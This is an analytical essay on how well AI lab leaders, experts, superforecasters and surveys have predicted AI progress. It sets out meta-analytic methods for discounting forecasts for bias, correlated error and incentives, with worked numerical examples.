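Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was "increasingly likely" to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI had not done so by then. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues', and in May 2026 the company still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue. Musk could reply that "increasingly likely" is not a probability. The phrase fits even a rise from a 2% chance to a 4% chance, so a forecaster who uses it can take credit if the event happens and deny being wrong if it doesn't.

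The deadlines for other predictions have not yet passed. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI might handle most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. That period ends in a few weeks. Anthropic's prospectus describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work, so whether Amodei was right will again depend on definitions, in this case what counts as handling most of an engineer's work.

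Amodei's forecast of AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners across many fields will be easier to score. In March 2025 he said he was 70 or 80% confident that it would arrive in two to four years. He supported this by recalling that in 2019 his group had predicted AI would be earning billions of dollars and helping people code within five years. Both happened, but a forecaster's memory of past successes is weaker evidence than a list of everything he predicted at the time.

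No such list exists for any lab leader. Journalists repeat the boldest claims, and most of the claims come without probabilities, so nobody can score their accuracy and compare it with other forecasters'. Musk's and Amodei's failed forecasts both gave dates that were too early, which fits the fundraising motive and self-selection equally well.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT allows a fairer comparison because both groups gave probabilities for the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

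| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

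Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes followed from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the evidence favours the experts by a ratio closer to that of a single question. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent.

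The experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did. That optimism made their climate forecasts worse and their AI forecasts better, just as the Japanese importers looked skilled because the yen happened to rise.

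Across all resolved questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. According to the summary of the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both the experts and the superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

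Individual participants still failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. The median may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend. For short-range questions like these, combining several people's forecasts seems to matter more than choosing the right kind of expert.

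### LEAP's first results

LEAP's forecasts have also been too cautious so far. In its 2025 surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, arrived in November 2026.

The 60% forecast was less accurate than it looks, because it covered more than fifteen years and the proof came within about a year and a half. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 8% by November 2026. The same calculation gives at least 14% for the most confident quarter of experts, who said 81% or more, and at most 3% for the least confident quarter, who said 30% or less. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to rise over time, which would make these figures even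 lower. The early proof supports the lab leaders' general view that progress is rapid, although none of their forecasts quoted here gave a date for solving a Millennium problem.

The experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve on a coding test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks larger than it was because the set had only 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one. A score of 33% on 15 problems is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

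LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 are not yet final, but they already look low. METR's result for Mythos Preview exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, about 10% and 13% above that result. Anthropic estimates that such task lengths have recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, AI would have passed both medians within three weeks of the Mythos Preview result and would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

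An Anthropic employee who had used Mythos Preview and gave a higher forecast in April would have been relying on better information, though the forecast might have looked like company hype. LEAP has too few lab staff to show whether they did give higher forecasts.

### The AI Digest survey

In a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. The research group Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. About 73% had some experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they were more like the AI safety community than like ESPAI's respondents.

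| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
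| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and much worse on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which used an outdated August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting total, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even forecasters who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

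Adjusting for labs' incentives can make a forecast worse, as it did for Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents lowered their forecasts because they thought labs would hesitate to report high scores that might bring more scrutiny. The labs reported high scores anyway. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Some may have made the same mistake about incentives there, but Epoch AI thinks the larger reason was that respondents underestimated how much AI could help a non-expert.

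People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate at forecasting benchmark scores. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who expected HLMI sooner tended to forecast higher scores. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt the tests measure what matters. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, even with more forecasters.

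### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Direct experience can also mislead people about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's test of whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the developers could use AI.

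The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Pay is unlikely to explain the developers' error, since they earned $150 an hour whatever the result and none of them was judging an employer's product. METR also asked outsiders to predict the result. Machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, expected AI to save 38% of the time, and economists, most of them academics, expected 39%. This is one of the few questions with a known result that both people from frontier labs and a group with little stake in AI have forecast. The two groups made nearly the same error, so comparing their forecasts would have revealed no bias.

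The developers could tell where AI would be more useful but overestimated how useful it would be. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help. If lab staff are similar, their forecasts of which abilities will arrive first may deserve more trust than their forecasts of when those abilities will arrive.

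The result also dates from tools that are now nearly two years old. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. The developers and tasks that gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, the same problem that non-response creates in ESPAI.

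In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic cited METR's work on overestimation and said the true figure was probably somewhat lower. It also said that its count of merged code per engineer, at eight times the 2024 level, was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Lab employees who say that AI has transformed their work are reporting a real experience, but that experience is a poor measure of how much faster the research is going.

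### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter. From this, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-run accuracy is so far little help in judging whose risk estimates are most credible.

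The test could have missed a moderate link. A score based on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and the groups hardly differed in accuracy. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, the correlation in the data would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of that size. The score also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the test did not show whether people who forecast AI well agree about AI risk.

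The superforecasters' errors about AI progress give some reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk, because LEAP's experts judged mass death by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. If the same ratio held for extinction, and the superforecasters had assumed that progress would certainly be slow, assuming rapid progress instead would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%. Even this generous correction leaves them below the experts' 3%, and benchmark results can't resolve the remaining disagreement.

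More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

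## How to compute a discount

Medical statisticians often have to combine studies that they trust to different degrees, and a reader can adapt their methods to AI forecasts. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) corrects each study for its expected bias, which is a shift in the sense used earlier, then gives less weight to studies where the size of the bias is more uncertain.

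### Separating bias from error

Each group's estimate has three parts:

estimate = truth + group bias + error

The group bias is whatever comes from being lab staff, academics or forecasters, such as the effects of pay and self-selection. The error is everything else that makes the group miss, including an honest misreading of the evidence. Nobody can observe these parts separately, so the reader describes them with three numbers. *m* is the bias the reader expects, τ (tau) is the uncertainty about that bias, and *s* is the typical size of the error. Then

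corrected estimate = estimate − *m*

weight = 1 / (*s*² + τ²)

The combined estimate is the weighted average of the corrected estimates. The formula adds squares because the variances of independent errors add up, and a variance is the square of a typical error. If the groups' errors are independent, no other set of weights gives a more precise average. The calculation doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, which helps because errors in forecast dates rarely do.

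Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and the doses and patients varied. Official British guidance had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies, but Turner and colleagues judged the biases in all eight. After they corrected for these biases, the injection still clearly worked and its estimated benefit was about 10% larger, but the estimate was much less precise, with almost three times the variance.

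The correction affected the largest study most. It had little random error, so uncertainty about its bias made up most of its total uncertainty. The same would happen to a survey of several thousand lab staff, because a large sample reduces *s* but not τ.

To set the numbers, each researcher considered what apparent effect a bias might produce if the treatment did nothing, and marked a range that seemed twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. A reader of AI forecasts can ask how far working at a lab would shift the date given by people who otherwise judged the evidence correctly. If the reader's range is "between eight years too early and two years too late", its midpoint gives *m* = −3 and half its width gives τ = 5.

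The reader can also calculate *m* and τ by estimating each cause of bias separately. Suppose pay makes lab dates 1 year too early, give or take 3, and self-selection makes them 2 years too early, give or take 4. Then *m* is −3, and if the causes are independent, τ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the causes have a correlation of 0.5, τ rises to about 6. Turner and colleagues warn that ignoring such correlations makes the result look more certain than it is.

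In medicine, measurements can inform these judgements. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine expert assessments of individual trials with the biases measured in large collections of earlier trials, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI forecasts by lab staff and outsiders, so *m* and τ will mostly be guesses, though the selection formula and the studies of other professions can keep them plausible.

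The estimates must also be answers to the same question. Turner and colleagues treat a mismatch as another bias and advise writing down the target question first. For example, LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the target is the overall median date for AGI, that date needs to move about seven years later before any correction for incentives.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Lab staff, academics and forecasters each predict when AI will reach some milestone. Lab staff have the smallest *s* because they see unreleased models, but their bias is more uncertain than the forecasters'. The academics and forecasters have an expected bias of zero, though their actual bias may differ.

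| Group | Date | *s* | *m* | τ | Corrected date | *s*² + τ² | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 2030 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 2033 | 41 | 45% |
| Academics | 2045 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2045 | 100 | 19% |
| Forecasters | 2040 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2040 | 52 | 36% |

The weighted average of the corrected dates is about 2038. A reader who ignored bias would weight the original dates by 1/*s*², which gives lab staff 59% of the weight and produces an average of 2035. Correcting only the lab date or changing only the weights would give a date between 2036 and 2037.

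The correction also makes the combined date less certain. Its typical error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 4.3 years, compared with 3.1 years if the reader ignores bias. The corrected forecast is therefore better described as "most likely between 2033 and 2042" than as 2038.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The decimals are there only to make the changes visible, since nobody could forecast such a date to within a tenth of a year.

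| Change | Combined date |
|---|---|
| None | 2037.7 |
| Lab staff have no expected bias (*m* = 0) | 2036.4 |
| Lab staff's expected bias doubles (*m* = −6) | 2039.1 |
| The reader is certain of the lab staff's bias (τ = 0) | 2035.8 |
| Uncertainty about the lab staff's bias doubles (τ = 10) | 2039.7 |
| Uncertainty about the academics' bias doubles (τ = 12) | 2037.0 |
| Uncertainty about the forecasters' bias doubles (τ = 8) | 2037.3 |

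The combined date is most sensitive to the uncertainty about lab staff's bias. Doubling that uncertainty makes the date two years later, while doubling the expected bias makes it 1.4 years later. Each extra year of expected bias moves the date by less than half a year because lab staff have less than half of the weight.

The weight given to lab staff matters so much here only because the groups still disagree after the correction. Lab staff's corrected date is 2033, while the other two groups average almost 2042. If lab staff had originally said 2038, their corrected date would be 2041, and even leaving them out would change the answer by only a few months. Comparing the corrected dates first shows whether the weights are worth much effort.

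Comparing the corrected estimates also helps check the assumptions. In the medical example, the correction removed all the disagreement that chance couldn't explain. Turner and colleagues say that if much had remained, they would have suspected a mistake in their judgements of bias or in their decision to combine those studies. (They use τ for this leftover disagreement rather than for uncertainty about bias.) In the invented example, the three corrected dates are no further apart than we would expect from their errors.

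The check can't detect a bias that all three groups share. Suppose everyone who studies AI closely enough to forecast it shares a bias that is typically 5 years in size but unknown in direction. The combined date stays at 2038, because the reader doesn't know which way to move it, but its typical error rises from 4.3 to 6.6 years. Turner and colleagues left shared biases out of their calculation and acknowledged that their studies probably deserved even less weight as a result.

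The example also treats bias as a fixed number of years. Measured from the end of 2026, moving a forecast from 2030 to 2033 lengthens the wait from about four years to about seven, or 1.75 times. If a lab employee expects the milestone in 2046, adding three years gives 2049, while multiplying the wait by 1.75 gives about 2061. Amodei's forecast about code is consistent with either kind of bias, since it was roughly a year too early and the wait was three or four times as long as he said. For dates more than a decade away, whether to add or multiply can matter more than the exact value of *m*.

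### Correcting risk estimates in odds

Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work for probabilities. A reader who thinks lab staff overstate risk by 5 percentage points would turn an estimate of 3% into −2%. Turner and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by choosing a scale on which biases plausibly add. For their medical outcomes, they used the logarithm of the odds.

A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If lab staff overstate the odds twofold, the corrected odds are 1 to 18, or a risk of about 5%. If they understate the odds twofold, the corrected odds are 2 to 9, or about 18%.

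| Stated risk | Corrected risk if staff overstate the odds twofold | Corrected risk if staff understate the odds twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |

Halving or doubling the odds almost halves or doubles a small risk but changes a large one proportionally much less, and the result always stays between 0% and 100%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding to their logarithm, so the bias model still works once the reader converts each estimate to log odds. An expected twofold overstatement of the odds means *m* = ln 2, or about 0.69.

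Nobody knows which way lab staff's risk estimates are biased, so their expected bias is zero and the estimates aren't adjusted up or down. But τ, the uncertainty about that bias, is large, so the estimates get less weight.

Reducing one group's weight still moves the combined figure if the groups disagree. Suppose lab staff put the risk at 10% and forecasters at 1%, and both have an *s* of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. If the reader treats both groups as unbiased, the average of their log-odds corresponds to a risk of 3.2%. If the reader thinks the lab's odds could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction (τ = 0.69) but still treats the forecasters as unbiased, the combined figure falls to 2.2%, even though nobody has shown that the lab staff exaggerate. If the forecasters' odds could be wrong by as much, the weights become equal again and the figure returns to 3.2%.

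The way of averaging matters even more in this example. Averaging the probabilities of 10% and 1% gives 5.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives 3.2%. Averaging log-odds suits a reader who thinks both groups' forecasts are imprecise measurements of the same risk. If the reader instead thinks that one group has understood the problem and the other hasn't, but can't tell which, it makes more sense to average the probabilities, because there is then an even chance that the right figure is 10%.

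### Why a thousand colleagues count as five

The worked example gave lab staff an *s* of 4 years without saying how many people had answered. If 1,000 employees erred independently, and each was typically wrong by 9 years, the error of their average would be 9/√1,000, or about three and a half months. But people at one lab see the same results and hear the same arguments, so many of their errors are the same error. If each pair of colleagues has errors with correlation ρ (rho), a group of *n* is worth only

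effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 colleagues and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1,000/200.8, or about five. The error of their average is then 9/√5, which gives the 4 years in the example.

| People in the group | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

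A group's effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. If ρ is 0.2, surveying 1,000 lab staff instead of 100 therefore adds almost nothing, while adding a few people from elsewhere could help a good deal. Clemen and Winkler proved more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

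Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of human-level AI, and the spread of answers doesn't reveal it, because a shared error moves everyone together. Measuring it takes many questions with known answers. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) used 16 such questions, for which 20 experts on ice sheets had each given ranges. The choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in those ranges, and the choice of expert explained less than 2%. On some questions nearly everyone had guessed too low, and on others nearly everyone had guessed too high.

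That pattern corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5, so on a typical question the 20 experts provided about as much information as two independent ones. AI researchers might share more or less of their error than ice-sheet experts, but a ρ of 0.2 is not an extreme assumption. It applies to the other groups as well, because superforecasters read the same published evidence and often one another's reasoning, and academics attend the same conferences.

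Shared error should enter the calculation only once, as either *s* or τ, because counting it in both gives lab staff's forecasts too little weight. If lab staff all misjudge how far current methods will go, the error belongs in *s* when it comes from reading the same misleading results and in τ when it comes from wanting their employer to succeed.

### Equal weights

The simplest alternative gives each of *n* groups a weight of 1/*n*. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes its main advantage, which is that it avoids errors in estimating the weights. In the worked example, equal weights with no correction for bias also give 2038, because the academics' later date happens to offset the lab staff's early one. If the academics had said 2060, the plain average would have risen to 2043, while the bias model would have given between 2040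 and 2041.

An equal-weight average also depends on how the reader divides people into groups. Splitting the academics into computer scientists and economists, both of whom say 2045, moves the average from 2038 to 2040 without any new evidence.

Extreme answers distort an average more when it is taken over individuals. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous misses are fairly common. He showed with simulations that averages of such forecasts may not stabilize as more people answer. If nine people say 2040 and one says 3000, the mean is 2136. Taking each group's median before combining the groups avoids this distortion, but it also hides minority views that may be well reasoned.

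### Weighting people by their performance

Roger Cooke also developed the best-known way of weighting experts by their performance. Each expert first answers test questions from the field, usually about ten, whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. One score measures whether the truth falls inside those ranges about as often as it should. Another measures how narrow the ranges are, since a wide enough range will always contain the truth. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero for experts whose ranges are too unreliable.

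Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee good uncertainty ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts. A standard statistical test rejected the stated probabilities of about three quarters of the experts. If AI researchers are similar, even those with no stake in the outcome will often be too sure of their dates.

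Early evidence for performance weights was too favorable. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the researchers had tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cooke and colleagues later used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights still did better in 42 of 49 studies, so the advantage seems real.

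Part of that advantage comes from narrower ranges rather than more reliable ones. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, from a World Health Organization project, reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of the project's panels. But *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* found that equal weights tended to produce more statistically reliable ranges, though much wider ones. A government preparing for early AI might prefer the wider ranges because they are more likely to contain the true value.

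The weights can also be unstable when there are few test questions. In the ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had all the weight in one version and none in another. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration.

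Errors can be correlated across test questions, just as they can across forecasters. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when one surprise affects many answers, well-calibrated experts can look poorly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to fail 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about AI benchmarks are especially likely to have this problem, as those in the XPT did.

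For human-level AI, the larger difficulty is finding any relevant questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters' accuracy on next year's benchmarks is a reasonable basis for weighting their forecasts of the year after. But the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk, so we can't use these weights to decide which of those estimates to believe. The weights also don't suit most existing surveys. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is close to how ESPAI works.

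### Ignoring people with a stake

A reader could instead leave out lab staff's forecasts. In the bias model, this means setting τ to infinity, which gives the lab's date no weight. The combined date in the worked example then moves from 2038 to 2042, and its typical error rises from 4.3 to 5.8 years. Turner and colleagues argue that excluding evidence is a stronger judgement than estimating its bias, because it treats the rejected studies as worthless and the remaining ones as perfect.

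Giving a whole category a reduced weight is less drastic. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gave randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and reports on series of patients 0.2. A reader could likewise give forecasts from academics and lab staff different weights. This is quick, but it doesn't correct the estimates, so it works only if the direction of the bias is unknown or someone has already removed the bias.

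Excluding a forecast makes more sense than discounting it when the speaker can adjust it to the audience. If investors always added three years to a chief executive's forecast date, the executive could name a date three years earlier, and no fixed *m* can correct for that. Staff who answer an anonymous survey among thousands of others have little reason to adjust their answers this way, so a reader might sensibly ignore a company's publicity but still use its employees' survey answers.

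Forecasting institutions can also use what lab staff know without having them collect the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that these institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they also want frontier labs to track how far AI is automating the labs' own research, because the labs are best placed to see it.

### Objections to discounting

Readers who discount a forecast because of who made it may skip the reasons behind it. Suppose a lab researcher argues that AI will complete month-long software tasks by mid-2028, because it could manage three-hour tasks in May 2026 and the length has been doubling every four months. A reader can look up the measurements and do the arithmetic. Going from 3 hours to a working month of about 160 hours takes just under six doublings, or roughly two years. The researcher's salary doesn't affect that calculation,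 so a discount should apply only to what the reader must take on trust, such as the judgement that the trend will continue.

A reader makes the reverse mistake if she changes her own forecast because of the researcher's argument and then counts the researcher's forecast of 2028 as further evidence, since that forecast rests mostly on the same argument.

Motives are also easy to invent. If lab staff forecast an early date, a critic can say they want to attract investors, and if they forecast a late one, the critic can say they want to avoid regulation. The best protection against this is to choose *m* and τ before seeing the forecasts. Turner and colleagues recommend hiding a study's results from the people who judge its biases where possible, though they admit that specialists often know the results already. A reader who would have blamed self-interest for either forecast doesn't know the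 direction of the bias and should set *m* to zero.

Another objection is that made-up inputs give the answer a precision it doesn't deserve. Turner and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with each assessor's judgements separately. The odds ratios ran from 0.25 to 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference. In the worked example, however, changing one assumption about lab staff moved the date from before 2036 to almost 2040. But a reader who simply trusts or dismisses the labs has also chosen values for *m* and τ, without stating them. Two people who write down their values can at least see whether they disagree about the direction of the bias or only about its size.

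Outsiders' forecasts need the same treatment, because forecasters have incentives even if nobody in the AI industry pays them. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found strong evidence, in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus, that people's preference for earlier rewards affects the probabilities they give. It suggests that this should lead to overestimates in several areas, including technological progress, and that the effect should be largest in long-range forecasts. The claim about long-range forecasts is untested because most of the platform's long-range questions have no answers yet.

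The XPT's superforecasters expected much less AI progress than occurred, which suggests that forecasters have the opposite bias. If the reader in the worked example decides that academics and forecasters are both five years too late, the academics' date becomes 2040 and the forecasters' becomes 2035. The combined date then falls from 2038 to 2035, where it was before any correction. A reader who corrects only the lab staff's date is therefore assuming that every other group is right on average, and that assumption can affect the combined date as much as the lab staff's bias does.

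A reader can also correct for the same bias twice. Suppose she subtracts the expected −3 years for employment and self-selection. Lab staff's original date was 15 years earlier than the academics', and she then attributes a third of that gap, another 5 years, to bias. Her total correction is now 8 years, and the combined date moves from 2038 to 2040. But the 15-year gap already included any effect of employment. She can estimate the bias from outside evidence or from the gap between the groups, but she can't add the two estimates. The gap alone also doesn't show which group is biased.

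A reader can also correct for the same bias twice, because estimates of risk depend on timelines. The lab researcher in the earlier example based on LEAP's figures gave rapid progress a 70% chance, which led to a risk estimate of 7.6%. A reader who thinks working at the lab led the researcher to overestimate that chance might reduce it to 50%, which lowers the risk to 6%. Halving the odds of that 6%, because the reader thinks lab staff exaggerate risk, would lower it to about 3%. This second cut is justified only if the researcher also exaggerates how dangerous AI would be at a given speed of progress.
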